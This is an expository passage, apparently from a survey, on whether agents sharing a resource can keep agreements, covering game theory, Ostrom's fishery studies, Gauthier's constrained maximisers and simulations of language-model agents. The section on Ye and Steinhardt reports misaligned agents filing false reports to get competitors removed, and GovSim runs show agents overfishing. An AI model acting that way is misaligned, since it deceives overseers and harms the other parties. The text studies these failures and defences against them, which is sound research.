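The calculation assumes that the other four agents keep their own promises, notice the breach at once and blame the right agent. It also assumes that no agent knows of a last round, in which it could cheat without consequences, that each is sure to survive to the next round, and that a thirtieth fish is worth as much as a first. The most important assumption is that the four can keep the cheat out without effort or loss to themselves, even though common-pool resources are defined partly by the difficulty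 of keeping anyone out.

If four agents can keep the fifth out, it is in their interest to do so. The 60 fish that remain after regrowth are too few to feed five agents for long but enough for four. If the four live on minimum rations, the lake is full again after four rounds, and they can then catch 12.5 fish each instead of 10. This makes the threat of expulsion believable, but any four agents could also gain by expelling a fifth who had done nothing wrong.

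If the others cannot exclude the cheat, they can still threaten to stop limiting their own catch. All five would then compete for the 60 fish, catch 12 each and leave none. The cheat's total would be 30 + 12d, so deterring the same breach takes more patience than it does with exclusion, as the last line of the table shows.

### More parties, seen less clearly

Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows that the project will fail unless he does his part. He thought it practically impossible for a thousand people to do the same, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. A larger group also makes the agreement harder to sustain at the lake. If N agents share the sustainable catch of 50 and a boat still carries 30, the threshold for d is 1 − 5/(3N). It rises from 0.67 with five agents to 0.83 with ten and 0.97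 with fifty, because each agent has a smaller share to lose.

Large groups also find it harder to tell who cheated. If honest agents have a one in ten chance of being wrongly excluded each round, keeping a promise is worth less, and the threshold for five agents rises from 0.67 to 0.74. Agents that see only the size of the stock have to punish everyone or no one, and a poor breeding season may trigger punishment when nobody has cheated.

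*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated anonymous dealings of this kind. Language models were told to be either selfish or public-spirited, wrote strategies, and turned them into programs that played 20 rounds. A program could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. Users in the simulation then tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In a common-pool game, groups of 4 ended up with 91% of the achievable welfare and groups of 64 with 15%. Weaker deterrence in large groups may not be the only cause of this gap. By chance, a group of 4 will sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited programs, but a group of 64 almost never will, and the high earnings of such a group attract imitators.

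### When punishment uses up the stock

The folk theorem assumes that the agents return to the same game after a punishment. But agents who punish a cheat by fishing harder return to a smaller stock. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) helps to show this with a model of two countries that fish the same waters. If they leave a stock of y, the next season opens with a stock of y^a, where a is between 0 and 1, so an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country values its catch by the logarithm, so extra fish matter less the more it has.

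Countries that managed the stock jointly would leave a fraction ad of it in the water each season. Countries that decide separately leave only ad/(2 − ad), because each expects the other to catch part of whatever it leaves. With a = 0.5 and d = 0.9, joint management leaves 45% of the stock each season and the fish war leaves 29%, and the stock settles at 0.45 and 0.29 respectively. Each country in the fish war takes 35% of the stock every season instead of 27.5%, but catches about 17% fewer fish because the stock is smaller.

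A return to the fish war is a credible threat, since neither country gains by fishing less while the other carries on. But it hurts the honest country as much as the cheat, and the damage continues after the dispute ends. A depleted stock also makes the next promise harder to keep. Suppose the five agents at the lake have 60 fish left and agree to hold the stock there, which allows them 6 each, while a boat can still carry 30. Leaving survival aside, the promise now holds only if 6/(1 − d) is at least 30, so the discount factor must be at least 0.8 instead of 0.67.

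### Bad habits that also enforce themselves

Repeated dealings make cooperation possible, but they don't rule out worse outcomes. If four agents are about to empty the lake, the fifth gains nothing by holding back, however patient it is. Universal overfishing is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor, and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect the agents to settle on a better equilibrium.

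In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), learning programs settled on the worse equilibrium. Five programs fished a lake like the one in the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, and each learned by trial and error from its own catch. Once trained, each tried to take about 48 tons from a full lake, and together they emptied it in the first month. The programs could observe only the stock, so they could not single out a cheat, but they could still have cooperated by each taking 10 tons from a full lake and trying to take everything from any lower stock. An agent that broke this rule by taking 50 tons, the most the game allowed, would have got only 4 more the next month, for a discounted total of 53.6. Taking 10 tons a month forever gives a discounted total of 100. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium, but programs of this type treat the others as part of the environment and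 do not take into account how they would respond.

The researchers' own method has each program learn which catch it would want everyone to take. When the programs synchronized their exploration, they learned to take 10 each and kept the lake full for all 12 months. However, a program using this method neither detects nor punishes an agent that overfishes.

### The temptation to forgive

Nobody wants to carry out a threat of mutual ruin, either. After the catch of 30, the lake holds 60 fish for the five agents. If they fish it empty, they get 12 each and nothing afterwards. If they forgive the breach, they can take 2 fish each for one round (again leaving survival aside), let the lake refill and go back to taking 10. Any reasonably patient agent prefers this, including the four victims. But a cheat that expects forgiveness gains 20 fish now and loses only 8 in the next round, so it gains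 by breaking the promise at every discount factor.

Subgame perfection does not exclude this problem, because it rules out only punishments that one agent would abandon alone. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies punishments that pass a stricter test, in which the parties can also agree to cancel them. Such a punishment must leave at least one party better off than a fresh start would, so that not everyone wants to cancel it. Exclusion can pass this test, since the four honest agents have more fish while the cheat is away. It also need not be permanent, unless missing a single round is fatal. At a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat excluded for three rounds loses the equivalent of 24 fish now, more than the 20 it gained by cheating.

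### Why large groups promise little

Countries that share an atmosphere cannot exclude any one country from cleaner air. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many of them would stay in a treaty if each could leave whenever it liked. In a simple version of his model, each unit of effort to cut pollution is worth 1 to every country, and an effort of q costs the country that makes it q²/2. A country acting alone chooses an effort of 1. If k countries sign a treaty and choose what is best for the signatories together, each makes an effort of k.

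Suppose one signatory leaves and its effort drops back to 1. It saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It loses k − 1 from its own lower effort, and another k − 1 because each remaining signatory stops counting the leaver's benefit and reduces its effort by 1.

| Signatories before one leaves | Costs the leaver saves | Benefits the leaver loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 |

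A treaty with more than three members therefore does not last, whether the world has five countries or two hundred. The other members could threaten to abandon all their efforts if anyone left, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too, so a country thinking of leaving has little reason to believe it.

A large group can do better by asking for less. A country that promised an effort of q but drops to 1 gains (q − 1)²/2 before anyone reacts. The gain is 0.5 if it promised 2 and 40.5 if it promised 10, so a weak threat may deter a country from breaking the first promise but not the second. Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would improve little on what the countries would do separately. This limits the advantage of having a penalty that grows with the value of the agreement, because the temptation to leave can grow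 faster.

### What talk adds

Talk can be useful in a repeated game even if nobody enforces agreements, whereas it was useless in the two-round lake game because no agent had a reason to keep its word. The repeated game has several equilibria, so an agent that hears the others propose 10 each for as long as everyone complies may find that complying is now its own best choice. Talk can also help agents that want to preserve the lake but have miscalculated how much it can sustain.

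GovSim, the 2024 simulation, tested this with language models. Five copies of a model shared a pool that regrew like the lake in the example. Each month, every copy decided privately how much to take, and the program then published the amounts and let the copies talk freely before the next month. The pool collapsed for good if it fell below 5 units, and a run lasted at most 12 months. Piatti and colleagues described the pool as a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute, and ran each version five times per model.

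Most models failed to sustain the resource, many of them in the first month. GPT-4o kept it alive to the end in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The other models in the main comparison never did. The agents could see who had overfished and would meet again the next month, so they had much of what the folk theorem requires, but being able to punish a cheat was evidently not enough to prevent overfishing.

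The researchers then removed the conversations for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. They report that communication reduced overuse by 21%, although their results section puts the difference at 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain, rather than threatening one another. About 54% of what they said was negotiation, 45% was information, and only 1% fell into a category that included both punishment and excuses.

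Many of the failures look like errors of reasoning. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch in isolation, the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. When they added one sentence to the agents' memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, survival increased by an average of four months. The researchers present this as moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody did that?". However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so part of the improvement may come from the agents not having to calculate it.

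Agreements reached by talking proved fragile when one party did not share their aim. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle down before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

### Newer models without binding rules

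Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and found that large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the added sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weak ones to fish more carefully. Many of the groups in Rehm's 2026 experiment that could talk but had no laws still failed. When the lake was plentiful, 72.5% of them kept the fish stock from collapsing through the end, and 52.5% did so without anyone starving.

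Higher success rates can reflect an easier game. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, used a similar pool that doubles each round, shared by four agents with equal powers. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each preserved it in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. But the agents also earned a share of whatever they left in the pool. An agent that took one more unit gained 1 point and lost 0.75 in the same round, for a net gain of 0.25 points instead of the usual 1.

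Scarcity also led agents to overuse a shared resource in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve that regrew fastest when it was half full. The agents were told to protect their own electricity supply, and they could not talk or see what the others had withdrawn. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 preserved the reserve when its regrowth could cover their demand, but they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when demand exceeded the fastest possible regrowth by 20%.

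The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, such users sustained the reserve, and with 0.90 they drained it under scarcity. Each user followed a fixed plan and never punished anyone, so patience alone was enough to sustain the reserve. The language models' results were close to those of the impatient users, though poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth would produce the same results. Giving the models more time to reason greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two.

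Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, provide stronger evidence that misunderstanding is part of the problem. They ran GovSim without conversation, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B. With an ordinary prompt, the fishery lasted 46.5% of the 12 rounds on average. This rose to 99% when the prompt had each agent first work out whether the resource must be divided and then take its own share. In larger groups sharing a pasture, some agents with the ordinary prompt each asked for half the pool. Half is the right amount for a single user, but they had failed to divide it by the number of agents.

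Even with the better prompt, the agents exhausted the pool in longer runs of the pasture and pollution versions. They usually took almost exactly half of it between them, which was sustainable, but then divided up the whole pool in a single round, leaving nothing to regrow.

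## The view that the parties can police an agreement themselves

Agents that can punish a cheat only by giving up their own restraint hurt the honest as much as the cheat. People who live off a real fishery usually have penalties that target the offender more precisely, such as shaming him, fining him or taking away his turn at the best fishing spot. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how such people hold one another to their agreements without a ruler.

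### Watching as a by-product of fishing

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) accepted that users who act separately may ruin what they share, but she did not accept that an outsider must therefore take charge. An outside enforcer has to know who took what, and it often doesn't. In the two-round lake game, overfishing brings an agent 6 extra fish, so a fine of 8 deters it. But suppose the enforcer judges each agent correctly only 70% of the time. A cheat then loses 5.6 fish to fines on average, and an honest agent loses 2.4. The difference of 3.2 fish is less than the 6 gained by overfishing, so the fine no longer deters it. With a fine of 8, the enforcer has to be right more than 87.5% of the time. A fine of 20 would work at 70%, but honest agents would lose an average of 6 fish each.

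Users often get the missing information without extra effort. In the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, one of Ostrom's cases, fishers drew lots for fishing spots at the start of the season and then moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone had turns at the good ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot was sure to arrive early. Anyone who had sneaked into it would meet the person with the most reason to object, so the fishers didn't have to pay a guard.

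Watching each other also eases the suspicion that worried Hobbes, that others will break the agreement. Ostrom argued that most users will keep a rule as long as they see most of the others keeping it. A fisher who checks on his neighbours sometimes catches a cheat, but more often he finds that they are keeping the rule, which gives him a reason to keep it too.

Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and drew from them eight design principles. Three of these bear directly on policing:

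- Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Users who break a rule face graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness of the breach and with repetition.

These principles support one another. People who helped to write a limit know what counts as exceeding it. Monitors who answer to the users have less chance to enrich themselves than Hobbes's sovereign does. A small first penalty allows for honest mistakes, and neighbours will impose it more readily than a ruinous penalty. Under another of the eight principles, users still depend on governments to at least leave them free to make their own rules.

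*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. The users' own rules lost their legal standing, and the governments lacked the money and staff to monitor use themselves, so in practice anyone could take from resources that legally belonged to the state. Ostrom also cited a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers' crude works of mud, rock and sticks gave higher yields than concrete and iron ones run by national agencies.

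The field evidence shows that self-policing is possible, which Hobbes and Hardin had doubted, though Ostrom acknowledged that overuse continues unabated in some places. The evidence is weaker on what causes success, because farmers who already trust each other may be more likely both to set up monitoring and to look after their canals. Ostrom and her colleagues ran laboratory experiments to separate the effects of talking, punishing and choosing rules.

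### Covenants with and without a sword

Hobbes had written that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested covenants alone, swords alone and the two together. Eight people sat at separate terminals and received either 10 or 25 tokens each in every round. A token placed outside the common pool earned a sure 5 cents. If the group placed X tokens in the pool, the pool produced

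F(X) = 23X − 0.25X²

cents, which the players divided in proportion to the tokens each had put in. One token in the pool therefore earned 23 − 0.25X cents, less for everyone with each token added. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and a token earns only 7 cents. Above 72 tokens, the players would have done better to leave the pool alone.

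The results below are percentages of the possible gain that the groups achieved. 0% means the pool earned them no more than the outside option, and 100% is the gain with 36 tokens. The equilibrium gives 39.5%. The figures come from Ostrom's later summary, which includes companion experiments.

| Condition | Tokens per player | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% |
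| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fines set by the experimenters, no talk | 25 | 39% |
| One talk, then fines set by the experimenters | 25 | 85% |
| One talk, group chose to have fines | 25 | 93% |
| One talk, group chose not to have fines | 25 | 56% |

Players in the talking groups first played ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they left their terminals and sat facing one another to talk, but they still made their decisions in private. They learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had broken the agreement but not who. Standard theory predicts that such talk changes nothing, because the players knew the experiment would end within two hours and could not enforce any agreement.

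Players with 10 tokens each exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. With 25 tokens the rate rose to 13%, as the temptation was greater. If the others kept to the best plan, a player who cheated could nearly double his gain from the pool with 10 tokens and raise it about two and a half times with 25. Scolding was often enough to bring a cheat back into line, even when the speaker could only complain that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". The 62% figure is uncertain, because a table reprinted in Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) gives 73% for the same condition.

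In the experiments with fines, players could see what each of the others had put in and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. They imposed many fines, mostly on those who had put in the most tokens, and they imposed more when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to the fee. Theory again predicts that nobody would pay, since the player who punishes pays the whole fee while everyone shares the benefit.

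Finally, the researchers invited back players who already knew the game and let them discuss whether to have fines, how large to make them and how many tokens to put in. Four of six groups adopted fines, ranging from 10 cents to a dollar. Members of these four groups broke the agreement in 4% of decisions, compared with 42% in the two groups that declined fines. The groups with fines reached 93% of the possible gain.

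The last comparison is the most favourable to the view that users can govern themselves, but it rests on only six groups, which chose for themselves whether to adopt fines. Groups willing to adopt them may have been more cooperative from the start. Their members also had more practice than those who had fines imposed on them, which could explain part of the difference between 93% and 85%. Breaches also had milder consequences in the pool than in the lake, because the pool was as productive as ever at the start of each round and nobody's survival depended on the outcome.

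### Why fines without talk did so little

When players could fine each other but not talk, the groups earned 39% of the possible gain, about what they would have earned at equilibrium. Ostrom found that the improvement disappeared after subtracting the fees and fines. When players had talked once beforehand, the groups earned 85% of the possible gain, or 69% after fees and fines.

A likely reason is that players who have not talked have no agreement to enforce. A player who is fined learns that someone thinks he took too much, but not how much he should have taken. One player may fine anything above 5 tokens while another regards 8 as fair. A single conversation lets the group agree on a number. Players then know what a fine is for, and they need fewer fines.

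Some players also used fines for revenge. Players fined for heavy use sometimes fined the lightest users, whom they suspected of having punished them, so the penalty fell on the people who were keeping the pool productive. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) describe it as well known that punishment among peers often fails to make groups better off if those punished can retaliate. In their own experiment, punishment had modest effects whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions.

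A penalty can also reduce goodwill. Ostrom describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor sent money to a second player, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine the second player for returning less than they asked for. Investors who had this option but didn't use it received the most, while those who demanded a large return and threatened a fine received the least.

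Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues found a similar effect of realistic outside enforcement when villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local forests played a version of the pool game. Some groups could talk. Others had a rule that limited everyone to the best amount, with a 1 in 16 chance each round that an inspector would check a given player. The groups that could talk used the forest less and earned more. The result counts against weak outside enforcement, which is what most forests have, but doesn't show how a well-informed inspector would have done.

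Talk also has limits. In another experiment that Ostrom reports, Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker let six of the eight players talk while the other two acted alone. When the two outsiders could put in as much as they liked, the six reached an agreement in only 31% of rounds, broke half of those they made and achieved 6% of the possible gain. When the experimenters limited the outsiders to between 4 and 12 tokens each, the figure was 80%. Unlimited outsiders took some of the gain directly, and any of the six could cheat and blame them for the high total. Face-to-face contact also seems to matter, since groups that communicated only by computer improved less than those that met. This is relevant to software agents that have no other way to talk.

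### Who pays for punishing

Everyone benefits from a rule against overfishing and from the work of enforcing it, including those who do none of that work. Agents that would gladly live under an enforced limit may therefore each leave the enforcing to someone else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

Suppose one of the five agents at the lake has taken 20 fish, which leaves each of the other four with 4 fewer fish in the next round, and that a fine would stop it from doing so again. If imposing the fine requires giving up 5 fish, no agent will do it alone, because it would save only 4. But the four would benefit from imposing the fine together, since they would save 16 fish in total by giving up the same 5.

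A lower price doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If punishing costs 3 fish, each agent would rather punish than let the cheat go free, but would like it even better if another agent did the work. An agent that punishes comes out 1 fish ahead. One that waits comes out 4 fish ahead if somebody else acts and gains nothing otherwise. Suppose the four decide at the same time, without talking, and all reason alike. They are then in balance only when each thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that at least one of the other three will act. If p is each agent's probability of punishing, this means that

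(1 − p)³ = 3/4

so p is about 9%. The chance that nobody punishes is (1 − p)⁴, or 68%, even though all four want the cheat punished. With nine honest agents instead of four it rises to 72%.

Talking can help here too. If the four agree that A will punish this time and B the next, A knows that nobody else will step in, so it is better off punishing. Two other solutions come from the field. At Alanya, the fisher with the claim to the spot was already there, so watching took no extra effort. Villages in the Italian Alps paid for monitoring by giving whoever reported a violation a share of the fine. Ostrom recounts that Marco Casari and Charles Plott tested the Alpine system in the laboratory. Players could pay to inspect someone else's use and keep the fine if that person had exceeded the limit. With strong fines, the groups reached 94% of the possible gain, or 77% after subtracting the cost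 of inspections.

All of these solutions still depend on an outside enforcer. The Alpine villages needed the regional government's approval for their rules, and they took offenders to court. In Casari and Plott's experiment, the computer revealed what the inspected player had taken, so an inspector earned nothing by accusing the innocent. If the other players had judged the case, rewarding successful accusations would have given inspectors a reason to lie.

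Many people punish rule-breakers without being rewarded for it. The scientific background to Ostrom's Nobel Prize (2009) notes that users of shared resources and players in laboratory experiments punish more readily than selfish players in a repeated game would be expected to. A group of purely self-interested agents might therefore have fewer members willing to punish unrewarded than Ostrom's groups did, and would depend more on arrangements that reward punishing.

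### A penalty that nobody has to impose

Another way around the problem is to build the penalty into the promises themselves. Matsushima (2023), in *Free-Rider Problem and Commitment*, studied agents that each choose a level of restraint a between 0 and 1. Agent i's payoff is

u_i = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) − c × a_i

where n is the number of agents and c, the cost of restraint to the agent that exercises it, lies between 1 and n. Restraint costs each agent more than it brings that agent, but everyone gains if all exercise it.

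Each agent first announces the most restraint it is willing to promise. A committee then assigns every agent a promise according to a rule fixed in advance. Under Matsushima's stepwise commitment rule, each agent's promise is at least the lowest limit anyone announced and at most its own limit. As more agents offer less than full restraint, the committee lowers the promises of those that offered more.

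If there are five agents and full restraint costs each of them 2, an agent that offers nothing saves 2 but loses the 1 that its own restraint would have brought it, for a net gain of 1. If the committee responds by lowering each of the other four promises by a quarter, the agent loses another 1 and is no better off for holding out. No agent has to volunteer to punish it, because the reduction follows from the rule.

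An agent that holds out despite the threat is harder to deal with, because the other four are then already down to three-quarters. To keep one of them from joining the holdout, the committee must be ready to lower the remaining three to one-half, and to deter a third holdout, it must be ready to lower the last two to one-quarter. Matsushima proved that in large groups with many holdouts, no rule can give every remaining agent a reason to cooperate while keeping promises close to what the agents offered. His rule lowers promises in steps, as the number of holdouts passes from one category to the next, and gives almost all the remaining agents a reason to cooperate.

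Matsushima assumes that agents keep the promises the committee assigns. Following Ostrom, he justifies this by proposing a hierarchy of small communities whose members trust one another. The rule punishes an agent for promising too little, but the community has to deal with an agent that promises to take 10 fish and takes 30.

### Language models that punish, imitate and vote

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds several of Ostrom's ideas into a simulated fishery. In each round, an agent decides how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch depends on that effort and on the fish stock. It must also eat a fixed amount. It can then punish another agent at a loss to itself, though the punished agent loses more. Next, it sees how well some of the others have done and may imitate them. Finally, every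 agent proposes a limit for the group, and all vote on the proposals. A run ends when the stock collapses or an agent starves.

The researchers first used ten agents that followed simple numerical rules. When they switched punishment off at round 15, cooperation broke down and the fish stock ran out sooner than when punishment continued. Heavier penalties generally helped groups last longer when the fish regrew at a moderate rate, though the effect was not linear.

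Gupta and colleagues then replaced the rules with language models, which received no payoff table and had to learn from experience how their catches affected the lake. The models proposed limits in ordinary language and judged for themselves who deserved punishment. To find out what imitation and voting contributed, the researchers removed one or both in runs of at most 50 rounds with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The figure below for the full version is derived from the other averages they give.

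| What the agents could do besides fish and punish | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16.2 |
| Imitate only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Imitate and vote | about 23 |

Most of the improvement came from voting on a limit. Imitation alone added little, probably because the agents with the best recent results had often overfished, and copying them spread overfishing. Groups that started out selfish and could vote but not imitate did especially well, lasting an average of 38.2 rounds. But the benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds and those of the other two models lasted 32.3.

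These results fit the laboratory finding that fines work better once a group has agreed on a number. They don't show how much punishment contributed among language models, because the researchers switched it off only for the rule-following agents. A voted limit can also be too strict. When the fish regrew quickly, some groups of smaller models that had started with altruistic beliefs caught too little, and agents starved even though the lake had plenty of fish.

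### When the reports are false

In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, agents could punish unwisely, but they didn't have to persuade anyone else to act. When a group removes offenders based on other members' reports, a cheat can try to get its rivals removed by reporting them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three settings: a social media site where agents advertise products and compete for users' votes, a contest between chatbots to give the answer users prefer, and a fishery based on GovSim with a stock of 3,000 fish. Each setting had written rules of conduct, and any agent could report another for breaking them. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

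Half of each population consisted of bad agents. The researchers trained some of these on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the three settings. They gave the others ordinary training but told them to win at all costs, and in some versions added a hint or an order to misuse the reports.

The simplest rule removed any agent as soon as it was reported. The agents trained on bad material broke the rules of conduct more often than the good agents. In the advertising and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report would get rid of a competitor. The rule protected hardly anyone, because it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

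In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas a fisher gains most when the agent taking the most fish is removed. Removing an agent that takes 30 fish a round saves three times as many as removing one that takes 10. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to report heavy users truthfully, at least while there is one to report. The agents instructed to win at all costs still reported others indiscriminately, and most of the fishery's agents were gone within three rounds.

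An obvious fix is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions, which reduced wrongful removals. However, an agent whose false report failed could file another in the next round. Removing any agent that filed a false report stopped this but also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

Their better rules keep a record of each reporter's reliability. An agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of

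(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

so a newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a score for the accused, and the small model checks the case only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough. But an agent can keep a fair reputation under this formula by mixing lies with true reports: after three of each, it still stands at 0.56. The stricter version replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), where k is a penalty factor, so each false report costs more than the one before. With k = 3, the same agent falls to 0.21, and it would take four reports from agents like it to trigger a check.

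The best rule wrongly removed half as many agents as the simple rule when both correctly removed agents at the same rate. The scores below compare the rules when the bad agents were those trained on bad material. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
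| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Growing penalties were the most dependable across all the kinds of bad agent, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 combinations. They were not the best choice in this version of the fishery, where reports were already mostly accurate and responding harshly to errors helped less. Every rule except the simplest also relied on an outside judge to check reports, and in all of them the simulation program carried out the removals. The agents did the monitoring, and tracking their reliability often left the judge with less to check.

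When the fishery's bad agents were told to win at all costs, a policy of removing every reported agent scored 0.81, worse than choosing at random. Weighting reports by reliability raised the score to 1.25, and adding growing penalties raised it to 1.91.

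## The view that agreements depend on what agents care about

A contract can't fine an agent for catching fish that nobody counted, and the communities Ostrom studied needed enough users willing to punish and to report honestly. Agreements may therefore depend on what the agents are like as well as on the rules. An agent might keep its word without caring about anyone else, or care enough about the others to hold back even when it has promised nothing. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that keeping one's word can serve one's own interest. More recent work argues that AI agents must also care about one another, because contracts have gaps.

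### An agent that keeps fair bargains

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, took up the question of Hobbes's fool: if it is rational to make an agreement, is it also rational to keep it when you would gain by breaking it? He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that serves it best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement even when it would gain by breaking it, as long as it expects the other party to keep the agreement too. If it expects the other party to cheat, it acts like a straightforward maximiser.

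A constrained maximiser need not be kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that Gauthier wanted to show that moral behaviour is rational even for people with no concern for one another. Keeping promises is in an agent's interest because others won't deal with it if they can see that it will break its promise as soon as it benefits from doing so, and it then loses the gains from cooperation.

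Gauthier also gave an exact test of fairness. Each party's concession is the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up, and a fair bargain makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the two-round lake game, each agent gets 20 fish without an agreement and could get at most 70 with one, a gain of 50. An equal split gives everyone 30 fish, so each agent concedes 80% of its possible gain. If a contract gives its proposer 70 fish and the other four agents 20 each, those four concede their entire possible gain. A constrained maximiser would see no reason to keep that contract, though a court would still enforce it.

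### When keeping one's word pays

Suppose agents meet in pairs, once only, with the same payoffs as in the two-round game. If both keep a promise to hold back, each gets 30 fish, and if neither does, each gets 20. An agent that cheats an honest partner gets 36 and leaves the partner with 14. The agents talk before fishing, and a constrained maximiser tries to judge what kind of agent it has met.

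Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and p the chance that two of them recognise each other (otherwise both overfish). Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a plain one for its own kind. Their average catches are then:

Constrained maximiser: 20 + 10pr − 6q(1 − r)

Plain maximiser: 20 + 16qr

A constrained maximiser gains 10 fish from each successful deal and loses 6 whenever a plain maximiser fools it. The plain maximiser gains 16 from each partner it fools. Being constrained pays if

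p/q > 1 + 0.6/r

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the result depends on how common constrained maximisers are:

| Share of constrained maximisers | Average catch, constrained | Average catch, plain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| 20% | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| 90% | 27.1 | 22.9 |

If q rises to 0.6, the constrained maximiser does worse at every share, even when nearly everyone it meets is honest.

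According to Koons (1994), Gauthier's central argument is that an agent is more likely to pass for a constrained maximiser if it is one. That makes p greater than q, but in this example p must be at least 1.6 times q, and the required ratio rises as honest agents become rarer. If fewer than 20% of agents are honest, an agent that turned honest on its own would only lose fish. A population of plain maximisers could therefore persist indefinitely. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that Gauthier's case works for one agent joining a population that follows fixed rules. If the others also choose their dispositions strategically, the case needs much stronger assumptions.

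### Pretending to be trustworthy

An agent that seemed trustworthy but remained a plain maximiser would do better still. If half the population are constrained maximisers, and a single agent of this kind is mistaken for one as often as real ones are recognised, it averages 26.4 fish, compared with 23.4 for a constrained maximiser. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls making this objection. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see their intentions. Since people can't always hide a plan to cheat while they negotiate, they do better to have no such plan.

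Parfit answered that this shows, at most, that an agent benefits from being trustworthy during the negotiation. An agent could sincerely promise to take 10 fish, then row out alone and change its mind on the water. If nobody will find out and it isn't negotiating a new deal, it gains by losing its honest disposition just long enough to break the promise.

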